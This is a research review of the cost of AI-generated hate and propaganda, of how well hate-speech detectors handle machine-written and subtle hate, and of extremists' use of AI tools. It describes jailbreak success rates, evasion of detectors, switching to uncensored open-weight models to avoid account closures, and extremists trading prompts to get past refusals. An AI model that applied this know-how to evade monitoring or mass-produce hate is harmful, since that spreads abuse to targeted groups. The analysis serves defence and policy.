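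With an average human cost of $0.44, an α of 5, a computing cost of $0.01 and a p of 0.75, each draft costs $0.088 in wages and $0.01 in computing. Dividing the total by 0.75 gives about $0.13 per usable post, so ten million posts would cost $1.3 million instead of $4.4 million. A campaign of that size is on the scale of a state operation, and there are precedents. From data that Twitter released, Musser estimated that the accounts linked to Serbia and those linked to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million times by the end of 2021.

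The least certain input is α. Musser took his range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who used AI to complete code, and reviewing slurs is a different task from reviewing code. The wages come from a few reports on one country. As a result, his estimate of the saving on a campaign of this size, about $3 million, has a wide 95% range, from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

The results for altered models suggest where p might lie for hate. If p depended only on how often a model complies, Sokhansanj's unmodified models, at 19.2%, would fall just short of breaking even, while the modified ones, at 80.0%, would save almost as much as any model could. Some real values will be lower, because some of the text will be too dull or clumsy to post, and others will be higher, because a user can drop the requests that a model tends to refuse and repeat the ones that work.

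### What monitoring adds to the cost

A hosted model brings the risk of losing an account. Let λ be the chance that any one output leads the developer to detect the misuse and close the account, and let *P* be the cost of getting a new account and resuming work. Unusable drafts can give the user away too, so each published post carries the risk of 1/p outputs:

**extra cost per post from monitoring = Pλ/p**

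Musser assumed that a closure would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average. In the worked example, a λ of 0.1% adds less than a cent to each post, and a λ of 1% adds nine cents. At about 3.4%, monitoring adds $0.31, which brings the total to $0.44, and the operation no longer saves money over using human writers. Musser's own estimate of this break-even point, averaged over all his combinations, is 4%, with a range of 0.9% to 12%.

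Developers can also look for the pattern that bulk requests form, so detecting one in every 30 outputs may be less demanding than it sounds. How often developers close such accounts is a separate question.

Monitoring has much less effect if the user can switch to an open-weight model. Suppose the open-weight model is 90% as reliable as the hosted one, so that 67.5% of its drafts are usable instead of 75%. A post then costs $0.145 with the open-weight model and $0.131 with the hosted one before any closures. The user will switch once monitoring adds more than the difference of about 1.5 cents per post, which happens when λ passes roughly 0.16%. Over 10 million posts, monitoring can therefore add at most about $145,000, compared with $3.1 million if the only alternative were human writers.

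Harsher penalties can't raise that maximum. If a developer demanded proof of identity and made each closure cost $100, the user would switch at a lower λ, but would still lose no more than $145,000 before switching. The maximum depends only on the gap between the two models, and at 99% reliability it falls to about $13,000. If a hosted model's safeguards reject so many requests that an altered open-weight model is more reliable, a paid operation has no financial reason to use the hosted one.

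Musser also puts the most that monitoring can add to costs at $740,000 when the hosted model is 75% reliable and the open-weight one 70%. This appears to be a mistake. His formula gives about $93,000 with the values used here, and at most about $930,000 with the most extreme values in his ranges, yet his stated 95% range extends to $3.0 million. Elsewhere he estimates that monitoring would add less than $250,000 if the open-weight model were 90% as reliable as the hosted one, which is consistent with the $145,000 above.

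Setting up an open-weight model costs money, so a hosted model can be the better choice for a small campaign. In Musser's example, an operation that spent $600 adapting an open-weight model to match a hosted one with a λ of 0.1% recovered the expense after roughly 130,000 outputs. Now that thousands of altered models are available for free, the threshold is probably far lower for anyone who already owns a suitable computer. At least one real operation seems to have made the choice Musser's analysis would predict, since a pro-Russian network's text most likely came from open-weight models of the Llama 3 family, according to *Propaganda Forensics* (2026).

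### Current prices and no human check

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Musser assumed 40 tokens per post. In 2023, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for its best model. Companies that host open-weight models now charge far less. Inferse's price catalogue, *Open-Weight Models in 2026*, lists one model at $0.14 per million input tokens, and Brain Drip, an anonymous website, lists another at about $1.10 per million output tokens. Neither source is authoritative, so the calculation below treats these prices as assumptions.

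If each request is 200 tokens long and each post 40, 10 million posts take 2 billion tokens of input and 400 million of output. The input costs $280 and the output $440, a total of $720, or about 0.007 cents per post.

| How the posts are made | Cost per post | 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write them | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| A model drafts, a person checks; computing at $0.01 a draft | $0.13 | $1.3 million |
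| A model drafts, a person checks; current token prices | $0.12 | $1.2 million |
| No human check; Musser's highest computing cost | $0.024 | $240,000 |
| No human check; current token prices | $0.00007 | $720 |

When a person checks a campaign's drafts, nearly all the money goes to that person, so cheaper tokens reduce the total cost by only about a tenth. Removing the checker reduces it from over a million dollars to less than a thousand, a far larger saving than any further fall in the price of computing would bring.

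Two other comparisons of human and AI costs leave out a reviewer, which is why their ratios are much larger than the threefold saving in Musser's example. In the 2024 work on election disinformation, ten articles a day cost an estimated $4,500 a month with human writers, $0.30 with a hosted Google model and $9 with an open-weight model on rented hardware. *Tailored Truths* (2025) estimates the computing cost of a 15-minute debate between a persuasive AI and a person at less than half a cent. That made the AI 28 times as cost-effective as human labour even at a wage of $0.50 an hour, and up to 147 times under other assumptions.

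The $720 may be too low. A reasoning model that produced 1,000 tokens per post would raise the output cost to $11,000. More importantly, the prices apply to unaltered models that a company runs on its own servers, where it could in principle watch for abuse. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through a large service. A person who wants an altered model will usually have to rent or own the hardware, and the table's $240,000 is a cautious upper figure for that. Someone with a home computer would mainly need time. At 50 tokens a second, writing 10 million posts would take about three months, though a day would be enough for 100,000.

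Publishing without checking the output also lowers quality. With a p of 0.75, a quarter of the posts, or 2.5 million, would be unusable by Musser's standard, and an automated system would publish them anyway. Some would be harmless nonsense, but others could expose the operation. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because nobody had read the output first. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that small models on ordinary hardware have brought fully automated production within reach, but also reports that the artificial personas expressed themselves so consistently that they could be easier to detect.

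How much the errors matter depends on the purpose. Musser thought most campaigns would keep a human reviewer because they depend on convincing, consistent posts, but he made an exception for those that only need to distract people. Harassment may be another exception, because someone who floods a target's inbox loses little if a quarter of the messages make no sense.

Without a reviewer, monitoring has almost no effect on where a paid operation gets its text. Under the same assumptions as before, with an open-weight model 90% as reliable as the hosted one, the user would leave the hosted model once account closures exceeded about one per 850,000 outputs. Monitoring could add at most $107 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. Closing accounts can still disrupt users who can't or won't switch, but it can't make automated text expensive for the rest.

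### What the cost model leaves out

Musser deliberately excluded the cost of accounts and distribution, and he notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Suppose that an account costs $1 and the platform closes it after 50 posts. Accounts for 10 million posts would then cost $200,000, nearly 280 times as much as the unchecked text. The total would be about $201,000, compared with $4.6 million for human writers using the same accounts. Automation would still be much cheaper, but by a factor of 23 instead of 6,000. If the platform closed each account after five posts, the accounts would cost $2 million, and no plausible change in token prices could offset the increase.

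The analysis also assumes a fixed number of posts when estimating how much money a model saves. A propagandist with a fixed budget might spend the savings on more posts. At $0.13 each, the $4.4 million that once paid for 10 million posts would pay for almost 34 million. Whether the operation could get that many past the platforms depends, again, on its accounts.

Musser's analysis also assumes that people choose the cheapest method, which he himself doubts. Russian operations were slow to adopt faked video, despite widespread predictions that they would use it, and he suspects that ease of use influences propagandists more than technical capability does. The Twitter networks that posted refusal messages were apparently using a hosted model with safeguards, although his analysis implies that adapting an open-weight model would have been cheaper for all but fairly small campaigns. Monitoring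 may therefore deter more people than the $145,000 figure suggests, because some will give up after a refusal or a closed account rather than look for an alternative.

The biggest problem in applying Musser's cost model to hate is that many people write abuse for free. A language model can't save them money, but it can save them time. At the midpoint of Musser's range, a person writes 15 posts an hour. If checking a draft is five times as fast as writing a post (α = 5) and three quarters of drafts are usable (p = 0.75), the same person could approve about 56. Sending one target 1,000 different messages would take 67 hours of writing by hand or about 18 hours of checking drafts. Generating the messages without checking them would cost seven cents. Most people would not spend 67 hours writing out of spite, but almost anyone with a grudge could afford the unchecked text.

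A developer's monitoring would also detect very little of a campaign of that size. If each request carried a 0.1% chance of losing the account (λ = 0.1%), someone who requested 1,000 messages from a hosted model would expect to lose one account. Replacing it would take a professional about an hour, but an impulsive harasser with a single account might stop there.

A language model also gives volunteers skills they lack. Musser points out that copied text, clumsy phrasing and mistranslated idioms have often exposed influence operations, and that a language model is much less likely to produce these. Someone who writes only in English could post hate in ten languages, and a poor writer could produce something that reads like an essay. A calculation based on wages leaves out these gains, so it understates what has changed for volunteers.

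Volunteers can also solve the account problem. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central hub uses AI to write a different version of a message for each of many volunteers. The labour is free, the text costs almost nothing, and if the volunteers post from their own accounts, the organiser doesn't have to buy or maintain any fake ones.

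## Whether hate-speech detectors catch machine-written text

Mass-produced hate content does harm only when somebody reads it. On a large platform, a hateful post may first have to get past a hate-speech detector, so the detector's errors partly determine how much of a campaign people see.

A hate-speech detector checks whether a text is hateful, not whether a machine wrote it. Developers have trained most detectors on posts by people, so they might miss hateful text from a language model just because it reads differently. AI companies would have the same problem, since they use detectors to filter what their own models write.

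### How detectors work and how researchers score them

A detector gives a text a score, usually from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text more likely to be hateful. The operator chooses a threshold and flags every text that reaches it. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used Perspective, a popular detector from Google, and treated any score of 0.5 or more as unsafe. The score depends on the whole text, which is an advantage over a list of banned words. As Surana and colleagues point out, a filter that blocks the word "kill" also blocks a discussion of killing cancer cells.

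Suppose that 20 of 100 posts are hateful and a detector flags 25 posts, 15 of them hateful. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, is 15/25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flags, is 15/20, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags, is 10/80, or 12.5%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

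**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Here F1 is 0.67 out of a possible 1. Lowering the threshold catches more hate but causes more false alarms. If the detector then flags 40 posts, including 18 of the 20 hateful ones, recall rises to 90%, but precision drops to 45% and F1 to 0.60. A low F1 can mean that a detector misses a lot of hate or that it flags a lot of harmless text, which are very different problems for a platform.

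### HateBench

*HATEBENCH* was the first systematic test of detectors on machine-written hate. Shen and colleagues used the 11,016 outputs about 34 identity groups that they had collected from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four small open-weight models, with and without jailbreaks. Two researchers labelled each output by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

They set aside 3,178 refusals and kept 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful. Among the texts they kept, 14% were hateful under normal use and 61% after a jailbreak. (If refusals count too, the shares are 9% and 45%.)

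The researchers then ran eight detectors on these texts and, for comparison, on human-written posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. Two, Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation, are commercial services, and anyone can download the other six. Each F1 score in the table is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1, all machine-written text | F1, GPT-3.5 text | F1, GPT-4 text | F1, human-written posts |
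|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.807 | 0.896 | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.793 | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.715 | 0.895 | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.724 | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
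| BERT-HateXplain | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

The four best detectors scored between 0.82 and 0.86. The choice between the top two, OpenAI Moderation and TweetHate, depends on whether it is worse to miss hateful texts or to flag harmless ones. Moderation caught 90% of the hateful texts and TweetHate 81%, but the published figures imply that Moderation also flagged about 19% of the harmless texts, compared with about 8.5% for TweetHate.

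All eight detectors scored higher overall on machine-written text than on human-written posts. Shen and colleagues found that the human posts were more varied and partly overlapped with the models' text. This may explain why detectors not trained on machine-written hate still worked on it.

GPT-4 was the exception. Perspective's F1 fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from GPT-4, and Moderation's fell from 0.905 to 0.658. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4's richer vocabulary, less predictable wording and harder-to-read text, and to its frequent swearing in harmless text. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless outputs, including some enthusiastic compliments, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective judged 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly but only 46.3% of GPT-4's.

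Results from Shen and colleagues suggest that Perspective caught nearly all of GPT-4's hateful text, although they concluded that detectors struggle to identify hate from more capable models. GPT-4 produced 321 hateful and 726 harmless texts. If Perspective wrongly flagged 53.7% of the harmless ones, or about 390, it must have caught roughly 98% of the hateful ones to reach its F1 of 0.621. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives a recall of about 94%. Nearly all of the decline in F1 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 therefore came from false alarms.

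The mix of texts also contributed. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 31% of the GPT-4 texts. A detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate on both sets would have lower precision on the GPT-4 texts, because a larger share of them were harmless and could be flagged by mistake.

The idea that newer models' text is harder for detectors to classify is also based on a single pair of models. TweetHate did almost equally well on both, and seven of the eight detectors did worse on text from OPT, a 2022 model, than on text from GPT-3.5. The people who labelled the texts disagreed most often about OPT's output, some of which was fragmentary, so the correct labels may have been unclear.

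F1 scores varied with the target of the hate. Perspective scored 0.933 on machine-written text about Christians and 0.667 on machine-written text about gay people. The researchers also removed one word at a time to see which words most affected a detector's output, and many of these were the names of identity groups. This makes a detector prone to flag harmless text about the people it is supposed to protect.

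All of these results are for text as the models first wrote it. When the researchers altered text to avoid detection, the strongest method they tested got it past the detectors in over 96% of tries.

### The 2026 follow-up

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, using the same requests and the same two jailbreaks. To the original six models they added GPT-5-nano and two open-weight models, GPT-OSS and the small Mistral-7B-Instruct. Of the 16,524 outputs, 5,054 were hateful, 5,899 were harmless and 5,571 were refusals.

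GPT-5-mini labelled most of the outputs because there were too many to label by hand. The researchers checked 900 of its labels and agreed with 87.6% of them. When it confused hateful and harmless text, it usually labelled harmless text as hateful.

| Model | Hateful outputs, original study | Hateful outputs, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
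| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | not included | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | not included | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not included | 1,253 |

Each model produced 1,836 outputs in each study. Neither jailbreak still worked on GPT-4, and only one still worked on GPT-3.5. Mistral's model wrote hate in 68% of its outputs, the highest share of any model. So whether a more recent model writes hate depends on its developer.

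The zeros are encouraging, but they show only that three OpenAI models resisted two old, public jailbreaks. A new jailbreak might still work, and anyone can alter GPT-OSS to remove its refusals. Other hosted models also produced hate in response to different requests. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write about the same 34 groups, and a panel of six automatic judges labelled 109,788 of the 791,283 usable texts as hateful. The share was about 4% for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 15% to 19% for the open-weight models. (Another figure in the paper implies a much higher rate for GPT-4o-mini.) The requests covered positive as well as negative views of each group, which lowers all these shares. Generating the whole collection took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor.

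OpenAI has replaced the version of Moderation that Shen and colleagues tested. Becker and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.838 on the original texts for both the old and new versions. The new version scored 0.941 on GPT-3.5 text and 0.658 on GPT-4 text, a gap as wide as before. Perspective scored 0.933 and 0.613, a slightly wider gap than in the original study.

The new version of Moderation did best on the follow-up's own texts, with an F1 of 0.891 against 0.835 for Perspective and 0.824 for TweetHate. Becker and colleagues warn that it probably led because an OpenAI model also supplied the labels. They also conclude that detectors do worse on text from GPT-5. But GPT-5-nano wrote nothing hateful in their tests, so they couldn't measure how much of its hateful text a detector would catch.

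Results depend heavily on the threshold for flagging text. The original study didn't report its thresholds, so the follow-up team inferred them from the data and then chose new ones that maximised F1. Small changes made little difference for some detectors, but HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain performed much worse outside a narrow range. With the new thresholds, nearly every detector flagged harmless text containing the word "gay", including a statement from someone glad to be gay. The follow-up paper reports 87 correct flags and 508 false ones from Perspective for texts about gay people. Those numbers must be wrong, because they add up to more texts than the dataset contains about any single group. The pattern is still plausible, since it disappeared when the team went back to the original results.

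Becker and colleagues found that the original evasion rates were somewhat too high. Six of the 120 texts in the original sample scored below one detector's threshold before anyone altered them. With a fresh sample, evasion succeeded about six percentage points less often on average. The new version of Moderation lowered the success rate by about five more points, but even the least effective evasion method worked about two-thirds of the time.

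### Training detectors on machine-written hate

Detectors can improve if developers train them on the kind of text they will face. Zhang and colleagues selected 67,452 of their texts, half hateful and half harmless, and retrained several existing detectors on them. The original Detoxify's F1 on the HateBench texts rose from 0.754 to 0.868. A small general-purpose language model with no earlier training on hate speech reached 0.889, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 (0.890) and GPT-4o-mini (0.892) when the researchers simply asked those models whether each text was hateful. (These scores count only the hateful class, so they are not directly comparable with those in the HateBench table.)

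The small model is also much faster. On one graphics processor it checked 520 texts a second, 96 times as fast as the researchers could get answers from Claude Opus 4.6. At those speeds, a million posts would take the small model about half an hour and Claude Opus 4.6 about two days. A platform could shorten Claude's time by sending it many requests at once, but it would have to pay for them.

The improvement didn't fully carry over to the human-written posts that Shen and colleagues had also used. No detector in the study scored above 0.73 on them, and Detoxify got slightly worse after retraining. Human reviewers thought people had written 59% of a sample of the machine-written texts, but such texts may still lack much of what makes real posts difficult for detectors.

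Detectors also struggle with new topics. Zhang and colleagues tested several on six topics that had emerged after the older training data was collected, such as mask-wearing and the attack on the US Capitol. GPT-4o-mini did best among the ready-made detectors, with scores ranging from 0.855 for anti-Asian hate to 0.390 for hostility about masks. The low score on masks may be partly a matter of definition, since mask-wearers are not an identity group in the United Nations' sense, and a detector that ignores abuse of them may be following its instructions. Still, retraining an open-weight model on only 540 new machine-written texts raised its overall score from 0.610 to 0.767. Language models that produce hate can thus also quickly produce training data for detecting it, provided that someone notices the new topic.

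### Hate without slurs

Most of the hate in HateBench is blunt. Implicit hate contains no slurs or threats and leaves the reader to draw the hostile conclusion. For example, a post might cite public safety or tradition in a reasonable tone to suggest that some group should be kept out. Language models are well suited to this kind of writing, which takes more skill than an insult.

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, took 4,745 hateful posts from existing collections and used a language model to write three increasingly subtle versions of each that made the same hostile point. They then ran 12 detectors on the texts and measured how many the detectors recognised as hate.

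| Detector | Original posts | Subtle | Subtler | Subtlest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

Detectors built specifically for hate speech, such as HateRoBERTa, did worst, and general-purpose language models did best. LlamaGuard3-1B, a small safety filter from Meta, missed nearly all of the subtlest texts.

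The drop is large, but the table overstates the number of real failures. Three trained reviewers checked 500 texts at each level, and a majority found a hostile point in 85% of the subtle texts, 76% of the subtler ones and 64% of the subtlest. A detector is arguably right to pass the remaining texts, which make up about a third of the subtlest level. By that standard, GPT-5-mini's 49.8% is closer to human judgment than it looks, although LlamaGuard3-1B's 0.6% is still very poor.

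Su and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms. A program that flagged everything would score 100%, and some of the high scores may come from detectors that flag too much. False alarms matter particularly for implicit hate, because the detectors had the most trouble with politics and social class, where a hostile argument can look a lot like ordinary policy debate. Many of these texts would break no platform's rules, so a platform would first have to decide whether to prohibit them.

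To find out why detectors failed, the researchers added the unstated premise of each argument to the text. One small model's recognition rate for the subtlest texts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They take this to mean that such models can detect hostility but don't infer the missing premise. That is a reasonable reading, but adding the premise also makes the text more openly hostile, so some improvement was inevitable.

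The rewritten texts seem realistic. Reviewers shown a mix of these texts and real posts from X could tell them apart only 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. A propagandist trying to persuade a wide audience would probably prefer this style anyway, but it would be less useful to someone trying to frighten a particular person.

### What the error rates mean at high volume

A detector with high recall can still miss a lot of hate if there is enough of it. Suppose a platform receives 990,000 harmless posts and 10,000 hateful ones a day, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 9,000 hateful posts and misses 1,000. It also flags 9,900 harmless posts, bringing the total flagged to 18,900. The table shows what happens if the number of hateful posts grows tenfold, if recall falls to 50%, or both.

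| Hateful posts a day | Recall | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | All posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99,900 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 9,900 | 14,900 | 34% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 9,900 | 59,900 | 83% |

A detector with 90% recall misses 1,000 of 10,000 hateful posts. If the number of hateful posts grows tenfold and recall stays the same, the detector misses 10,000. The platform would have to raise recall to 99% to keep the number of misses at 1,000. If the extra posts are also harder to recognise and recall falls to 50%, readers could see 50 times as many hateful posts as at the start.

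The usual measures could hide an increase in missed hate speech. Between the first two rows, F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.90 because hate makes up a larger share of the posts, so the detector appears to improve even though ten times as much hate gets through. With 100,000 hateful posts, a fall in recall from 90% to 50% reduces the number of flags by 40,000, which could be mistaken for a drop in hate speech.

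If people review flagged posts before removal, the number of moderators limits how many posts a platform can remove. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, assume that a moderator reviews 100 posts an hour for eight hours and that three moderators check each post, so 18,900 flags a day need about 71 moderators and 99,900 need about 375. If the platform still had only 71, and they reviewed flagged posts in no particular order, they would remove about 17,000 hateful posts and leave about 83,000 online, 83 times as many as before the tenfold increase in hate. The platform could instead remove every flagged post automatically, but that would also delete 9,900 harmless posts a day.

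Hate is rarer in practice than the 1% of posts assumed in the example. Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. That rate still amounts to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day. At the same rate, a million posts would include 2,900 hateful ones, and nearly four out of five of the example detector's flags would be false alarms.

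A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic as well. The 8.5% implied for TweetHate on the HateBench texts would produce about 84,000 false flags from 990,000 harmless posts. Those texts were unusually difficult because, unlike most posts on a platform, they were all about identity groups and many contained swearing. But when Tonneau and colleagues tested detectors on their representative tweets, they found no threshold for any detector that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate, but most of what it flagged was harmless. Among the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets, 38% on average were merely offensive, meaning crude or aggressive without attacking a protected group. Perspective made much the same mistake with GPT-4's swearing.

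Detectors are more useful for deciding which posts people should review first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper from largely the same team, reports that reviewing the top 1% of a day's tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most of the languages and countries studied. In *NaijaHate* (2024), which covers Nigerian Twitter, reviewing the top 1% (9,200 of about 920,000 tweets a day) caught 60% of the hate, and reviewing the top 10% caught only 76%. A sudden flood of blunt machine-written hate would fill the top of the list and push subtler posts further down, where reviewers might not reach them.

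In practice, Twitter missed far more than the 10% in the example. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. They estimate that even with the best public detectors, the number of moderators the company reported could have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. The tweets predate ChatGPT, so a platform can leave most hate online even without language models adding to it. A better detector would have achieved little without more moderators to act on what it flagged.

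A detector gets several chances to catch an account that keeps posting. If it catches half of hateful posts and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of five. But with a 1% false-alarm rate, an ordinary user who writes 50 harmless posts has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once, so a platform can't safely close an account after one flag. The detector's errors also may not be independent, because posts generated by the same model from the same instructions could all share a feature that the detector misses. Against such campaigns, a platform may do better to look for coordinated accounts than for hateful text.

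## How extremists and their supporters have used AI tools

Because machine-written text costs little to produce and detectors are imperfect, someone could flood a platform with machine-written hate. Some of the best evidence on whether extremists are doing this comes from their own conversations about AI tools. For the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism report *Say it's only fictional*, Molas and Lopes (2024) studied dozens of far-right groups and discussion threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit.

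They searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and collected more than 100 posts from late 2023 to the summer of 2024, along with 7,082 replies, 5,552 photos and 816 videos. They reviewed this material by hand and kept 337 items, including comments about AI, hateful images that appeared to be AI-made, and advice on making more. Those items are about 2.5% of everything they collected, but this figure does not measure how much far-right content comes from AI, because the search terms led them to threads that were already about AI and they were mainly interested in how people got past safeguards and avoided bans.

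### How users helped one another

Many of the conversations began with someone asking which tool had made a picture, or which one accepted long song lyrics. Other users would name a tool that had worked for them. Some also posted the wording they had used, while others would share it only in private messages because they expected to lose their accounts if they posted it publicly. When nobody had a ready answer, several people would try different approaches and report the results. One group got a tool to produce racist jokes this way.

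When a popular tool became stricter, users recommended others with fewer restrictions. They made their content with the laxer tools and then returned to the large platforms, where the audience was, to post it. A developer with strong safeguards therefore has little influence over what appears on a platform if a weaker tool is available elsewhere.

Group members who had been banned from a tool also told others what had triggered the ban, how long it lasted and where they had gone next, so the others learned the tool's limits without having to test them.

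A few users had more technical plans. Some suggested training an open-weight model themselves, and one dubbed a recording of a Nazi meeting from German into English and promised to share the technique. But Molas and Lopes concluded that creativity mattered more than technical skill.

Some people paid others to make content, at prices from $2 a post to $25 for five minutes' work. Molas and Lopes calculate that a producer could earn $2,400 in an eight-hour day, but that would take 96 jobs at the top price, and they give no example of anyone earning so much. Even the lowest price, $2, is more than four times Musser's average of $0.44 for a short post by a human writer. The buyers may have wanted images, or the market may have been too small for competition to lower the price.

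### What got in their way

The same threads contain many complaints that ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E and Bing refused forbidden requests or produced something harmless instead. One user said all the established public image generators were useless for swastikas. Another complained that a song generator had ignored his lyrics and stopped after 32 seconds. Molas and Lopes think the tool probably recognised the lyrics as extremist and deliberately changed them, but an ordinary software limitation would explain the result equally well.

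Some methods stopped working. Users said they could no longer make certain kinds of images, and one was fairly sure that developers had blocked his method. Other methods still worked, but only after five to ten tries. Retrying is a minor nuisance for someone who wants one picture to share with thousands of people, but a much bigger problem for someone who wants thousands of different texts, unless they automate it.

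Users who kept trying also risked losing their accounts, which developers suspended after repeated violations and eventually closed for good. One user, noticing that only 23 people were still posting in a thread, guessed that Bing had banned almost everyone else. According to Molas and Lopes, a ban also covers the internet address of the user's device, which prevents the person from opening a new account. Users still traded advice on how to regain access.

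Fear of exposure changed people's behaviour even when a tool worked. They warned one another that the authorities might be reading their prompts, and some believed that Microsoft could trace images made with its software. Others saved copies of their work in case free tools began to charge. Molas and Lopes suggest that some users would refuse to pay because a credit card could identify them.

Molas and Lopes judge that developers' rules had been fairly successful at disrupting these users, and that language models in particular had become harder to misuse. They also conclude that the groups were succeeding in bringing extremist material into the mainstream, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They didn't measure how many people saw the content or compare its volume with that from before AI tools. They quote users who boasted that public opinion was turning their way, but those users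 believed in the campaign and are poor judges of its success.

The sample also can't show how common any of this is, because it consists of conversations about how to overcome obstacles. It misses people who got what they wanted at the first attempt and so had no reason to ask for help, as well as any who gave up after a refusal without mentioning it.

Much of the material was images, but the researchers also describe songs and videos. Their examples of text include racist jokes and flattering accounts of life in Nazi Germany that users obtained from ChatGPT. They do not describe anyone automating a jailbreak to produce thousands of messages.

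### Propaganda in 2025 and 2026

Images and video also feature heavily in more recent research. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), a two-part analysis from VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, draws on a longer report about four kinds of extremist: jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists, and loose networks that celebrate violence for its own sake. All four used AI to make or edit images and videos, but for different purposes.

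Jihadist supporters mostly avoided gore, which can trigger moderation, and human faces, which their doctrine forbids them to depict. They preferred lions, horsemen and scenes of prayer, usually with religious songs or other elements that made the meaning clear to followers. Extreme-right users illustrated antisemitic conspiracy theories and mixed Christian and Nazi symbols. They also depicted mass murderers as cute or comic characters, typically with their victim count written across the picture. Some of these images received many thousands of likes, comments or other engagements on platforms such as TikTok.

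A user could make some of this content without a jailbreak. A request for a picture of a lion breaks no developer's rules, and the extremist meaning comes from a song, a caption or a reference that the audience understands. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue that AI-made extremist content often falls below the threshold for moderation because many rules focus on well-known names and slogans, direct incitement and help with weapons. SoftHateBench found a similar weakness in text detectors, which recognised blunt hate far more often than subtle versions of the same point.

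Some extremists still look for jailbreaks together. Prior (2026), in *AI Chatbots Emerge As New Terror Planning Tools For Al-Qaeda*, cites two researchers at Moonshot, a counter-extremism organisation unrelated to the Chinese AI company. They saw extremists on Telegram swapping prompts and links to chatbot conversations, discussing how to get the answers they wanted, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This closely resembles the cooperation that Molas and Lopes described, except that these users were willing to pay. OpenAI can cut off everyone sharing a subscription by closing one account.

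According to Prior, propaganda has been the main use of AI by groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda over the past three to four years. But an analysis for GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, found that terrorist and extremist content was still produced mainly with traditional audio, video and image tools. Islamic State's Afghan branch tried an AI-generated newsreader in 2024, but this had not become standard practice. AI video has improved considerably since then, so AI's share of propaganda may have grown, but VOX-Pol describes what extremists make without estimating that share.

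Extremists also seem to lag behind other groups in automation. Neves (2026), one of the two Moonshot researchers, writes in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that extremists increasingly use AI for translation and propaganda, but that cybercriminals cause the most sophisticated and scalable harms. This fits what Hughes and colleagues saw on underground forums. Neves warns that the boundary between the two groups is eroding. An extremist who wanted to automate hate content could therefore copy or buy a method that criminals had already developed.

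### What Tech Against Terrorism's tests add

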